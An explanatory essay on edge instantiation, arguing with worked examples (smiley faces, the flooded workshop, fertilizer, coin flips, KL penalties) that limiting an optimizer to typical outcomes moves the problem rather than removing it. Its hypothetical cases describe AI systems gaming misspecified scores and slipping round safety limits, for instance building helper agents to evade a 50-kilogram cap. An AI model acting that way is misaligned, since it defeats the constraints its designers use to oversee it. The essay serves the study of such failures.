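# Why restricting an optimizer to typical outcomes relocates edge instantiation instead of removing it

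## Edge instantiation and the proposal to stay with typical outcomes

Edge instantiation is a problem that some AI safety researchers expect in systems that search for the best way to do what people have asked. People express what they want as a score, and the system looks for the option that scores highest, which tends to be an extreme case that those people would not recognize as what they asked for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the problem and sketched a possible remedy, in which the system chooses only among options that resemble ones people have already approved. One argument against this remedy is that it moves the problem instead of removing it.

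In this literature, an optimizer is anything that compares options and picks the one with the highest score. Examples include a route planner and an algorithm that adjusts a neural network to minimize its errors. An optimizer's feasible set is the set of options it may choose from, such as the routes along existing roads for a route planner. Designers usually care about more than the score measures. An option's true value is how good it is by the designers' standards, including whatever the score leaves out. For example, a planner that scores routes only by travel time will send lorries past a school as children arrive if that route is fastest, even if its designers care about the children's safety.

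A score can agree well with true value on ordinary options and diverge from it once somebody optimizes hard. Economists know a version of this as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a former chief adviser to the Bank of England. If a central bank steers by the quantity of one kind of asset, that quantity may stop being informative. McIntyre (2000) quotes an old encyclopaedia's explanation, which is that financial institutions can easily devise new kinds of asset. The popular wording of the law comes from Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about examination performance. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, gives it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

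*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. In one, the score is simply an imperfect proxy for the goal, so a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get a decent team but not the best one. The mechanism closest to edge instantiation is "extremal" Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the choice out of the range where score and goal were correlated and into a range where they behave quite differently, often with little warning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount.

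### Smiling faces and a flooded workshop

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines whose basic emotion would be love for humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then wire the result into more intelligent machines as their reward. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent machine with such a goal might tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. A machine maximizing the number of smiles would get more of them this way, because a given amount of matter yields vastly more molecular smileys than smiling people.

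Hibbard thought this absurd. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) argues that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley from a human face, and that the story needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to make that distinction. *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's answer, argues that telling two things apart is a different task from knowing which of them counts. If people have marked three smiles in a training set as positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative, a rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits every label. A rule that excludes them fits too, because the set contains no molecular smileys. Which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalizes, and its intelligence does not determine that.

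That seems right but incomplete. Yudkowsky added that even if the machine's concept of a smile matched Hibbard's in every case, a sufficiently powerful machine could still fix human faces into permanent smiles and copy them. These would be real smiles on real faces, but without the happiness Hibbard cared about. In 2004 Hibbard amended the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce whatever it classed as people expressing agreement.

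Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If an optimizer controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. In the smile example, a machine with M grams of matter that uses m grams per smile can make at most N = M/m smiles. The score depends directly only on N, but halving m doubles N, so the machine shrinks each smile to the smallest thing that still qualifies as one. This happens often rather than always because the trouble comes from variables that compete with the score for the same resources. If the colour of a smile has no bearing on how many the machine can make, the machine gains no score by pushing colour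 to an extreme. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with a formal version of the idea, in which leaving some human preferences out of the objective can be catastrophic once the system uses resources optimally.

Russell compared the pattern to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which also supplies the other standard example. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk that Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in 2016, takes it from the Disney film *Fantasia*, where an enchanted broom keeps pouring buckets of water into a cauldron until it overflows. Yudkowsky conceded that a cartoon is fictional evidence. In the most naive version of the example, the agent's score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron. The designers had four buckets in mind, but four thousand score higher, so the agent floods the workshop.

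The designers might now forbid the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. Four modest buckets fit under that limit, so the plan they want is still available. But the agent uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which build more agents, and the workshop floods again. The limit removed one extreme option from the feasible set. The highest-scoring option left was also extreme, and the moderate plan still ranked somewhere in the middle.

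Perhaps the fault lies in a score that keeps rising with more water. The designers could replace it with an all-or-nothing goal:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full, and U = 0 if it is empty.

Four thousand buckets now score no higher than four. But the agent cannot be certain that the cauldron will be full, so it maximizes the expected score, which is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, where p is the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose four buckets give p = 0.999. Building helpers to keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks down or somebody removes water, might raise p to 0.9999, so the agent builds them. Since p never quite reaches 1, some further precaution can always raise it a little. Yudkowsky pointed out a plainer defect in the same talk, which is that the goal gives no weight to a flooded workshop or a dead bystander, though the designers care a great deal about both.

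Having the agent stop at "good enough", for instance by accepting any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, does not rule out the flood, which meets that threshold as the four buckets do. If any earlier step in the agent's planning ranks candidate plans by some other criterion, such as how little disk space they take up, the flood may be the first plan to meet the threshold.

These cases are imagined, and the conclusion rests on assumptions one can reject. If human values were simple enough to write down completely, the highest-scoring option would also be the best one, however odd it looked. A weak optimizer may also never find the extreme options. If a machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people, its designers will see nothing wrong until it acquires other ways. For this reason, Yudkowsky regarded edge instantiation as mainly a problem of advanced systems and distrusted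 patches that seem to work on weak ones.

### Conservative concepts and conservative planning

A patch like the 50-kilogram limit forbids a specific bad thing. Yudkowsky's remedy, described in *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, instead tells the system to stay near good examples. One part of the remedy covers what the system makes, and the other covers how the system makes it.

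A conservative concept is a simple rule that also classifies as few things as possible as positive. In Yudkowsky's example, someone has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, but 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a very simple rule that fits these answers, but it also admits −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which have little in common with 3 and 19 except being odd. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits as well and admits only nine numbers. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and admits seven. The narrowest rule admits only 3, 5, 13 and 19, which makes it useless for finding anything new. A conservative learner would settle on the second or third rule, whereas an ordinary learner would tend towards the first.

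Like 9 to the power of 999, the molecular smiley fits the simple rule but is otherwise unlike the training examples.

Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for a burrito that is a real burrito and safe to eat. People show the system five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups does not exclude poison unless one of the negative examples was poisonous. Adding a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the negative examples may teach the system to avoid botulinum but not ricin, and adding one with ricin would still leave out radioactive iodine. The designers would have to think of every danger in advance. With a conservative concept, they can rely instead on the five good burritos containing none of these things. The rule still has to allow a sixth burrito whose exact molecules differ from those of the first five. It also has to apply to burritos in the world rather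 than pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical to a camera.

In the discussion attached to the entry, one reader asked whether all this amounts to a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. The reply was that every classifier tries to avoid them in some sense. What sets this problem apart is that the training examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers do not know about, so that the system lacks the information to work out what they meant and can only stay very close to what they approved. A proposed formula from the same discussion makes the trade-off visible:

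loss = 100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (complexity).

Here wrongly accepting an item carries a hundred times the penalty of wrongly rejecting one, and λ sets the weight of simplicity relative to accuracy.

Nobody had worked out a method at the time. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed conservative concepts among eight open research problems. Their example is a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and should make a fairly average screwdriver. If its concept is as simple as possible, it may make tiny screwdrivers because they are cheaper. If its concept is as narrow as possible, it may report that it cannot make any screwdriver, since it cannot exactly duplicate one of the 10,000. Taylor and colleagues could not yet say what a reasonable middle point would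 be, or whether conservative concepts form a natural kind. Any answer also needs a measure of how close a new object is to the old ones, and several such measures exist.

The other part of the remedy, conservative planning, applies the same preference to methods. Other things being equal, the system should make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, as people usually do, rather than by building molecular machinery. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI watches human players run around in a game and then has to get a box to the far end of a room, using an agent that can fly. A conservative plan keeps the agent on the ground, like the players the AI watched. This restraint is meant to catch what other safeguards miss. If a flaw in another safety measure led a system to plan to turn all the matter within reach into pink cars, the plan would include steps, such as taking stars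 apart for material, that resemble nothing anyone has approved.

Yudkowsky hoped that this would directly address edge instantiation, since a system that stays in the middle of what people have already classified as good does not go to the edge. He also hoped that such a system would avoid outcomes its designers had never imagined, and that it would keep using familiar kinds of options even after it could find many new ones. He claimed only partial success for it. Applied to Hibbard's smiles, he wrote, a conservative system might produce smiles only on living human heads experiencing pleasure, and only by known means, "such as only administering existing drugs like heroin". That is closer to what Hibbard wanted than molecular smileys are, but it is still not what he wanted.

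Yudkowsky went on to generalize the difficulty in the heroin example. To the extent that designers rely on conservatism to keep a powerful optimizer safe, the definition of "conservative" must have no loopholes, because the optimizer will select for options that exploit them. He thought the central notion might be simple enough to have none. He also thought it possible that even a fairly simple and conservative concept would include some dangerous instances, and that strong enough optimization would find one when searching everything classified as conservative for the maximum by some criterion. He sketched two ways to strengthen the proposal against this but presented neither as a solution.

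The relocation claim extends that warning to any typicality model, meaning a learned function that rates how much an option resembles past approved ones. The options the model accepts, its accepted region, become the optimizer's feasible set. The highest-scoring option in that set will tend to lie at its edge or to be a false accept, which is an option that passes the model although it differs from the approved ones in some respect that matters. If the claim is right, limiting an optimizer to typical outcomes changes where edge instantiation happens but does not stop it.

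## What "typical" can mean

Researchers use at least four definitions of "typical", and the extreme options that an optimizer tends to pick can count as typical under one definition but not another. Let p(x) be the probability that a source of ordinary options, such as people's past behaviour, produces option x.

- Support: the limit admits every option with p(x) > 0.
- High density: the limit admits every option whose p(x) reaches some threshold. For quantities that vary continuously, p(x) is a density, meaning probability per unit of length or volume, and it yields a probability only when added up over a region.
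- Typical set: the limit admits options whose probability is close to the usual level, and it excludes unusually probable options as well as unusually improbable ones.
- Learned score: the limit admits every option with s(x) ≥ τ, where s is a function that a machine-learning system has learned from examples and τ is a threshold.

### A thousand coin flips

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and somebody flips it 1,000 times. A particular sequence with k heads has probability 0.6^k × 0.4^(1000−k). That is about 2^−737 for all heads and about 2^−971 for a particular sequence with 600 heads. All heads is therefore the single most probable sequence, yet nobody will ever see it. Runs with exactly 600 heads are far more common, at about 2.6% of all runs, because about 2^966 different sequences have that many heads. Nearly all other runs have close to 600 heads.

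The typical set captures this. Information theorists measure how surprising a sequence is by −log₂ p, in bits. The average surprise, or entropy, of this coin is

H = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.971 bits per flip.

A sequence of n flips belongs to the typical set if its own surprise per flip is within a small margin ε of that average:

| −(1/n) log₂ p(x₁, …, xₙ) − H | ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.03, the set contains every sequence with 549 to 651 heads, which covers about 99.9% of runs. The all-heads sequence carries only 0.737 bits per flip, so it falls outside the set.

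A high-probability limit admits any sequence with a probability of at least 2^−1001. It has the same lower cut-off as the typical-set limit, 549 heads, but no upper one. Fewer than one run in a thousand would pass one limit and fail the other, so a test on ordinary runs would hardly distinguish them. But an optimizer that earned a point for each head would choose all heads under the high-probability limit and a sequence with 651 heads under the typical-set limit.

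The smallest set that holds most of the probability also includes the all-heads sequence. *Asymptotic Equipartition Property* (2013), a sheet of solved seminar problems, works through 25 flips of the same coin. With ε = 0.1, the typical set runs from 11 to 19 heads and has a probability of about 0.94. To build the smallest set with a probability of at least 0.9, one adds sequences in order of decreasing probability, starting with all heads.

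The typical set also includes some suspicious sequences, because membership depends only on a sequence's probability. A run of 600 heads followed by 400 tails is as probable as any other sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails, so the set includes it, although anyone who saw it would suspect a trick. A learned score that also rejected runs of more than 30 identical flips might do better, but it would still admit a sequence that repeats heads, heads, heads, tails, tails 200 times.

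| Limit | All heads | 600 heads, then 400 tails | Five-flip pattern repeated | All tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | admits | admits | admits | admits |
| Probability of at least 2^−1001 | admits | admits | admits | rejects |
| Typical set, ε = 0.03 | rejects | admits | admits | rejects |
| Typical set plus a limit on runs | rejects | rejects | admits | rejects |

*The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020) points out that statisticians also use "typical set" more loosely, to mean wherever most samples fall.

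Density and typicality also differ for continuous quantities. In a bell-curve distribution with d independent dimensions, each of variance 1, the density is highest at the centre, but when d is large, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √d from it. With 100 dimensions, only about 0.2% of samples come within 8 units of the centre. A point of very high density can therefore be atypical, as noted in *SCOPED* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

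Density also depends on how one describes the options. Suppose a machine makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, every length being equally likely. Described by side length, all the cubes have the same density. Described by volume, a cube with a side of 0.1 metres has 100 times the density of a cube with a side of one metre, because the volumes of small cubes crowd into a narrow range. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a suitable change of description can give the options any ranking by density one likes. It can also make the density uniform, in which case neither a density threshold nor a typical-set test separates anything from anything else. No information is lost in either case, since the change can be undone. They conclude that somebody has to state the assumptions about what counts as an anomaly, because even a perfect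 density model does not supply them. (Coin sequences escape this problem, since relabelling separate outcomes does not alter their probabilities.)

### Actions, plans, outcomes and causes

A designer also has to decide whether to measure how typical each action is, or the whole plan, its outcome, or the causes behind what the system observes. The answers can differ. Buying a bag of flour is a typical action, but a plan to buy every bag in the city is atypical. Taking an odd route to work is an atypical plan with a typical outcome.

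Causes matter because observations can leave out what people care about. The poisoned burrito looks safe to a camera, and a system meant to produce smiles might put pictures of smiling faces in front of its own camera. Arbital's entry on conservative concepts therefore proposes drawing the boundary around the system's model of what caused the images. That seems right, but it is harder to do because the system has to infer the burrito from the image, and a wrong inference about the poison leads to a wrong rating.

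### Limits, penalties and divergences

Suppose t(x) is a typicality rating between 0 and 1. A hard limit tells the optimizer to maximize the score among options with t(x) ≥ τ. A penalty tells it to maximize

score(x) − β × (1 − t(x)),

where β sets the price of being atypical. Take an ordinary plan with a score of 10 and a rating of 0.9, and a strange plan with a score of 100 and a rating of 0.2. A hard limit at τ = 0.5 rules out the strange plan whatever its score. A penalty with β = 50 leaves the ordinary plan with 5 and the strange one with 60, so the optimizer picks the strange one. Raising β to 200 reverses the order, until somebody finds a strange plan that scores 1,000. The hard limit has a weakness that the penalty lacks, which is that it gives no credit for being more typical than the threshold requires. Between plans rated 0.51 and 0.99, only the score counts.

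Arbital's entry also describes a planner that shows an unusual step to a person instead of discarding the plan. This would help if, for example, the plan with the fewest side effects used an unfamiliar method.

Some proposals compare the system's whole pattern of choices with that of a base policy, meaning a trusted or imitative way of acting. They need a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Write P for the system's distribution over options and Q for the base policy's. Three common measures are:

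Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Chi-squared divergence: χ²(P‖Q) = Σ ( P(x) − Q(x) )² / Q(x)

Total variation: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ | P(x) − Q(x) |

Say there are two plans, and the base policy chooses the unusual one 1% of the time while the system chooses it 10% of the time. Then:

KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.144 nats (the unit for natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits)

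χ² = 0.09²/0.99 + 0.09²/0.01 ≈ 0.818

TV = ½ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.09

The measures come apart when the system moves further away or the unusual plan is rarer.

| How often base policy → system chooses the unusual plan | KL (nats) | χ² | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 10% | 0.144 | 0.818 | 0.09 |
| 1% → always | 4.61 | 99 | 0.99 |
| one in a million → always | 13.8 | 999,999 | 0.999999 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event, so it cannot exceed 1 and barely separates the last two rows. Chi-squared grows in proportion to the rarity of what the system does, while KL grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. Both are infinite if the system ever does something outside the base policy's support. KL also depends on the order of its arguments. In the 10% example, KL(Q‖P) is about 0.071 nats, half of KL(P‖Q).

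### The intended region and the accepted region

Under any definition of "typical", the designers have a set of options in mind and a rule that they hope will pick it out. That set, the intended region, contains the options that resemble past approved ones in every respect that matters, and the designers know it mostly through examples. The options that the typicality model accepts form the accepted region, and of the two regions, only this one affects the optimizer's choices.

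False accepts are options inside the accepted region but outside the intended one, such as the repeated five-flip pattern for someone who wanted random-looking sequences. Wrong rejections of good options are much easier to measure. Designers can set τ so that the model accepts, say, 99% of approved examples kept out of its training, which fixes the rate of wrong rejections for options of that kind. This doesn't measure the rate of false accepts, because that would require examples of everything outside the intended region.

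A learned score can also measure something other than what its designers intended. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors built from image classifiers. Some measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the image's label. In one test, the classifier had been trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and a distance-based detector had to pick out dogs as unfamiliar. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random dog as less familiar than a random image from the trained classes, was 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. Telling the three trained classes apart did not require the features that separate dogs from cats, so the classifier had not learned them.

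### House numbers that scored higher than the training images

One way to try to avoid this is to model the approved examples themselves, without labels. Generative models do this by learning a density over images, and a simple rule then rejects any image whose density is too low. Christopher Bishop suggested such a rule in 1994, and researchers still regarded it as promising in 2017.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that likelihood can fail badly as a test of whether an input resembles the training data. A Glow model was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, and then tested on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072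 dimensions, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same reversal, as did a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference.

The reversal ran only one way, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues traced this to pixel values, which have similar averages in the two collections but vary less in the house numbers. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, and images of one flat colour, the counterpart of all heads, had the highest likelihood of all those tested.

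A year later, much of the same team took up that comparison in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019). They observed that Glow never generated anything resembling a house number, despite giving house numbers high likelihood, and proposed rejecting images whose likelihood is too high as well as too low. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It failed when Glow was trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10 images, because both sets had nearly the same likelihoods. An image can have exactly the usual likelihood and still show the wrong thing, as with the 600 heads followed by 400 tails.

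Researchers have since disputed how much typical sets explain. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites work that blames errors in the models' estimates, and other work that blames low-level image features shared across datasets. Estimation error cannot be the whole story, because a perfect model can produce the reversal too. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an equation that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem derived in 2022. Let F be the familiar data, U the unfamiliar data, M the model, and L the average log-likelihood that M gives to each. Then

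L(F) − L(U) = KL(U‖M) − KL(F‖M) + H(U) − H(F).

If the familiar data are much more varied than the unfamiliar data, H(F) can outweigh the other terms and make the difference negative. For example, let F be 1,000 flips of the 60% coin, U a source that always yields all heads, and M an exact model of the coin. The right-hand side is then 737 − 0 + 0 − 971 = −234 bits, so M gives the unfamiliar data a higher average log-probability than the familiar data, even though M is exact.

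Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to the house numbers. With enough noise, Glow's likelihoods separated them from the familiar images almost perfectly. Detection worked about as well when Glow received only noise, with the amount based on how little the original image resembled stored familiar ones. Glow's likelihood evidently depended much more on the randomness of its input than on what the picture showed.

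These results concern particular models of images and do not carry over to every kind of data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that the reversal is rare in tabular data. For images, though, repairs were still appearing in 2026, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that most earlier ones reduce the model's evidence to one or a few numbers. The house numbers were ordinary photographs that nobody had selected to fool Glow, and a low-density rule would have let them through even without an optimizer searching for its mistakes.

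## Why the best allowed option tends to lie at the edge of the allowed region

Somebody who tests a typicality model on house numbers looks at whichever ones come up. An optimizer looks for the accepted option with the highest score. According to the relocation claim, this search leads it to bad options even when ordinary accepted options are fine. The argument has four premises:

1. The typicality model learns its accepted region from examples, and that region differs from the intended one.
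2. The highest-scoring accepted option lies at the edge of the accepted region or is a false accept.
3. Options at the edge and false accepts tend to have low true value.
4. The agent really does search for the highest-scoring accepted option.

Therefore the agent will tend to choose an option with low true value, although the typicality model accepts it.

The house numbers and the poisoned burrito are strong evidence that a learned region differs from the intended one. False accepts can occur anywhere in the accepted region, and not every agent searches for the maximum, but much of the reason the best allowed option tends to lie at the edge is elementary mathematics.

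### The boundary theorem

Suppose the allowed region is closed and bounded, meaning it includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity. Suppose also that the score is continuous, so a small enough change to an option changes its score only slightly. If the score has no local maximum in the region's interior, its highest value in the region lies on the boundary.

A continuous score always reaches a highest value somewhere in a closed, bounded region. Any point with that value must lie on the edge, because if it were inside the region it would be a local maximum, and by assumption there are none.

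The assumption holds whenever more of something always scores better and an option inside the allowed region leaves room for a little more of it. For example, a planner that scores options by the amount of water in a cauldron can improve on any such option by adding a little water.

Discrete options, such as written plans, have no boundary in this geometric sense, but a similar argument works if we define which plans are neighbours, for instance those that differ in a single step. Suppose that whenever the model accepts a plan and all its neighbours, one of the neighbours scores higher. Then the best plan in a finite accepted region must have a neighbour that the model rejects.

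When the allowed region is a polygon, a linear score always has a maximum at a corner, though other points may tie with it. *LP Formulation and Geometry*, a set of university lecture notes, defines an extreme point as a point of the region that is not a mixture of two others. A polygon's extreme points are its corners, while a disc's are its whole edge. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives an example of a tie from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding high-scoring behaviour. If several answers to a maths problem earn full marks, a corner solution always gives the same correct answer, but a solution that mixes correct answers scores just as well.

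### Too much fertilizer

Suppose a farmer's past choices vary in two ways. Let x be how much fertilizer he spreads compared with his usual amount, and let y be something that does not matter, such as the time of day. Both follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is x, because the designers noticed that fertilizer helps crops, but the true value also counts the damage done by too much of it:

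true value = x − x²/2.

The true value is highest at x = 1, where it equals 0.5. The true value of past choices averages −0.5, since x averages 0 and x² averages 1.

With no typicality limit and enough fertilizer to reach x = 100, an optimizer chooses x = 100, which has a true value of 100 − 5,000 = −4,900. If the typicality model accepts only choices inside a disc of radius r around the origin, the optimizer goes to the edge, at x = r and y = 0, because the score has no local maximum inside the disc.

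| Radius of disc | Share of past choices accepted | Score of the best accepted option | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 39% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 68% | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 86% | 2 | 0 |
| 2.45 | 95% | 2.45 | −0.55 |
| 3.03 | 99% | 3.03 | −1.57 |
| No disc, x up to 100 | 100% | 100 | −4,900 |

The optimizer picks a point on the edge of each disc, as the relocation claim predicts. But restricting it to the disc that holds 95% of past choices cuts the damage from 4,900 points to about half a point, leaving the farmer only slightly worse off than with an average past choice. With a disc of radius 1.5, he does better than with an average past choice.

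How large the remaining damage looks depends on whether it is measured against the average or the median past choice. A few past choices with far too much or too little fertilizer pull the average true value down to −0.5, while the median past choice has a true value of about −0.05. The exploitable margin of the 95% disc is how far the true value of its highest-scoring option can fall below that of an ordinary option. This margin is 0.05 against the average and 0.5 against the median.

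### The price of loosening the limit

A constraint is binding if the optimizer would score higher without it. Its shadow price is the score gained by loosening it slightly, per unit of loosening. In the example, increasing the disc's radius by 0.01 raises the best possible score by 0.01, so the shadow price is 1 per unit of radius, whatever the radius.

The same loosening changes the true value by 1 − r per unit of radius, which is a gain when the radius is below 1 and a loss when it is above 1. At a radius of 2.45, every extra 0.01 of radius raises the score by 0.01 and lowers the true value by about 0.0145. Someone who watched only the score would see the same benefit from relaxing the limit at every radius, so moving from a 95% disc to a 99% disc would look like an improvement even though the true value fell by about a point.

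The model would not get rid of the edge by rejecting options that score too well. Arbital suggests a definition of "conservative" that treats an option as exceptional if it is the only otherwise conservative one with some special property that the search targets. The point at the edge of the disc fits that description, since no other accepted option scores as high. But rejecting only that point leaves others arbitrarily close to it, and rejecting everything above x = 2.4 creates a new edge at 2.4. Yudkowsky also saw a problem with self-reference, since any event the AI plans might count as special because the AI planned it.

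### A hundred dimensions

A disc is a poor guide to high-dimensional balls, which have most of their volume near the surface. Shrinking a ball's radius by 5% leaves 0.95^d of its volume, where d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions that is about 90%. In 100 dimensions it is 0.6%, so 99.4% of the volume lies within 5% of the radius from the surface. An option drawn uniformly at random from such a ball will almost certainly be near its edge, even without any optimization.

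In high dimensions, the variables that put an option near the edge therefore matter more than its closeness to the edge, which is not in itself a bad sign. Suppose the farmer's choices varied in 100 independent ways instead of two, with the same score and the same true value. Ordinary choices would lie about 10 units from the centre, with x contributing very little of that distance. A ball that holds 95% of them has a radius of about 11.15. The optimizer can use the whole distance for fertilizer by setting x to 11.15 and everything else to 0, which gives a true value of about −51. Fewer than one past choice in 10^28 has an x that high, yet this choice is allowed because its total distance from the centre is only a little above normal. It would also pass a test that rejected choices unusually close to the centre.

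The limit still removes about 99% of the damage that the optimizer would do without it. But the loss is now roughly a hundred times the average choice's −0.5, where in two dimensions it barely exceeded that. The disc's reassuring numbers depended on there being only one irrelevant direction in which past choices could vary. With 99 such directions, a limit on total distance leaves a great deal of room for an extreme value in the one direction that raises the score. (A model that checked x separately would reject the plan, so the result depends on what the model measures.)

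### Penalties without an edge

A penalty for departing from a base policy has no cut-off, so an optimizer subject to one may never meet an edge. The score can still overwhelm typicality. Suppose a system maximizes its average score minus β × KL(P‖Q), where P is its own distribution over options and Q is the base policy's. The best P gives each option its probability under Q, multiplied by exp(score/β) and by a constant that makes the total 1. For any two options a and b, the constant cancels:

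P(a)/P(b) = Q(a)/Q(b) × exp( (score(a) − score(b)) / β ).

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to explain why image generators learn to exploit flawed scores. If the base policy is equally likely to choose a and b, the first factor is 1, and the score alone determines their relative probability. When the higher-scoring option has the lower true value, the system favours the worse option, and the penalty does not prevent this.

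In the fertilizer example, the choices x = 2.4, y = 0 and x = 0, y = 2.4 are equally typical, but the first has a true value of −0.48 and the second a true value of 0. The system is about 11 times as likely to choose the first with β = 1, and about 120 times as likely with β = 0.5. When options differ in typicality, the less typical one is at a disadvantage, but a higher score can offset this. An option that the base policy chooses a thousand times less often than another becomes equally likely to be chosen once its score is higher by β × ln 1,000, or about 6.9β.

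The penalty moves the system's whole bell curve to the right, to a centre at x = 1/β, without changing its width. The average true value is then

1/β − 1/(2β²) − 1/2.

With β = 1 this is 0, better than the past average of −0.5. It falls back to −0.5 at β = 0.5 and to −40.5 at β = 0.1. β has the same role here as the radius had for the disc, and no boundary marks where things go wrong.

Studies of language-model training describe the same balance. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is small enough, any advantage in score outweighs closeness to the base model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a KL penalty needs careful tuning because it opposes the pressure from maximizing expected score without removing it.

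He and colleagues also measured the effect of a penalty. They trained an image generator to produce legible text, using the text's accuracy as the score, and rated the images with HPSv3, a separate model of which images people prefer. The generator began with a text accuracy of 0.58 and a preference rating of 9.70. After 600 training steps without a penalty, accuracy had risen to 0.92 but the rating had fallen to 8.32. With β = 0.01, accuracy reached only 0.86, but the rating rose slightly to 9.89. This is indirect evidence about true value, because HPSv3 is itself a learned approximation of people's judgement, but it fits the fertilizer example, where the right amount of restraint gives up some score and avoids the damage.

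### When the best option is inside

The boundary theorem does not apply if the score peaks inside the region. If the designers had scored fertilizer by −(x − 1)², the optimizer would choose x = 1 in any disc with a radius above 1. The limit would not bind, so its shadow price would be zero.

Engineers might expect the optimum to lie away from the edge, since Akin's eighth law of spacecraft design is that it is almost always somewhere in the middle. The mathematician John D. Cook takes this to mean that things which look linear in the middle are non-linear enough at the extremes to move the optimum back toward the middle. He suggests that if a model puts the optimum at an extreme, an unrealistic part of the model may be the cause. One of his readers suspected selection bias, since people tend to think of a problem as an optimization problem when its answer isn't obvious.

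In the fertilizer example, the law is right about the true value, which peaks at x = 1. The score is highest at the edge because it omits the x²/2 cost. An imperfect score is the kind of unrealistic model Cook had in mind, so his observation counts against the relocation claim only where the score includes enough of the real costs.

A reader commenting on Arbital proposed a score that might, by design, peak inside the allowed region. The system would hold a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky replied that this was not obviously equivalent to his own proposal, a conservative concept. Suppose a system learns the simplest rule that separates fresh burritos, labeled positive, from stale ones, labeled negative, without also trying to keep the rule narrow. It may end up maximizing the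 probability that an item satisfies this rule, and it can push that probability to an extreme like any other quantity.

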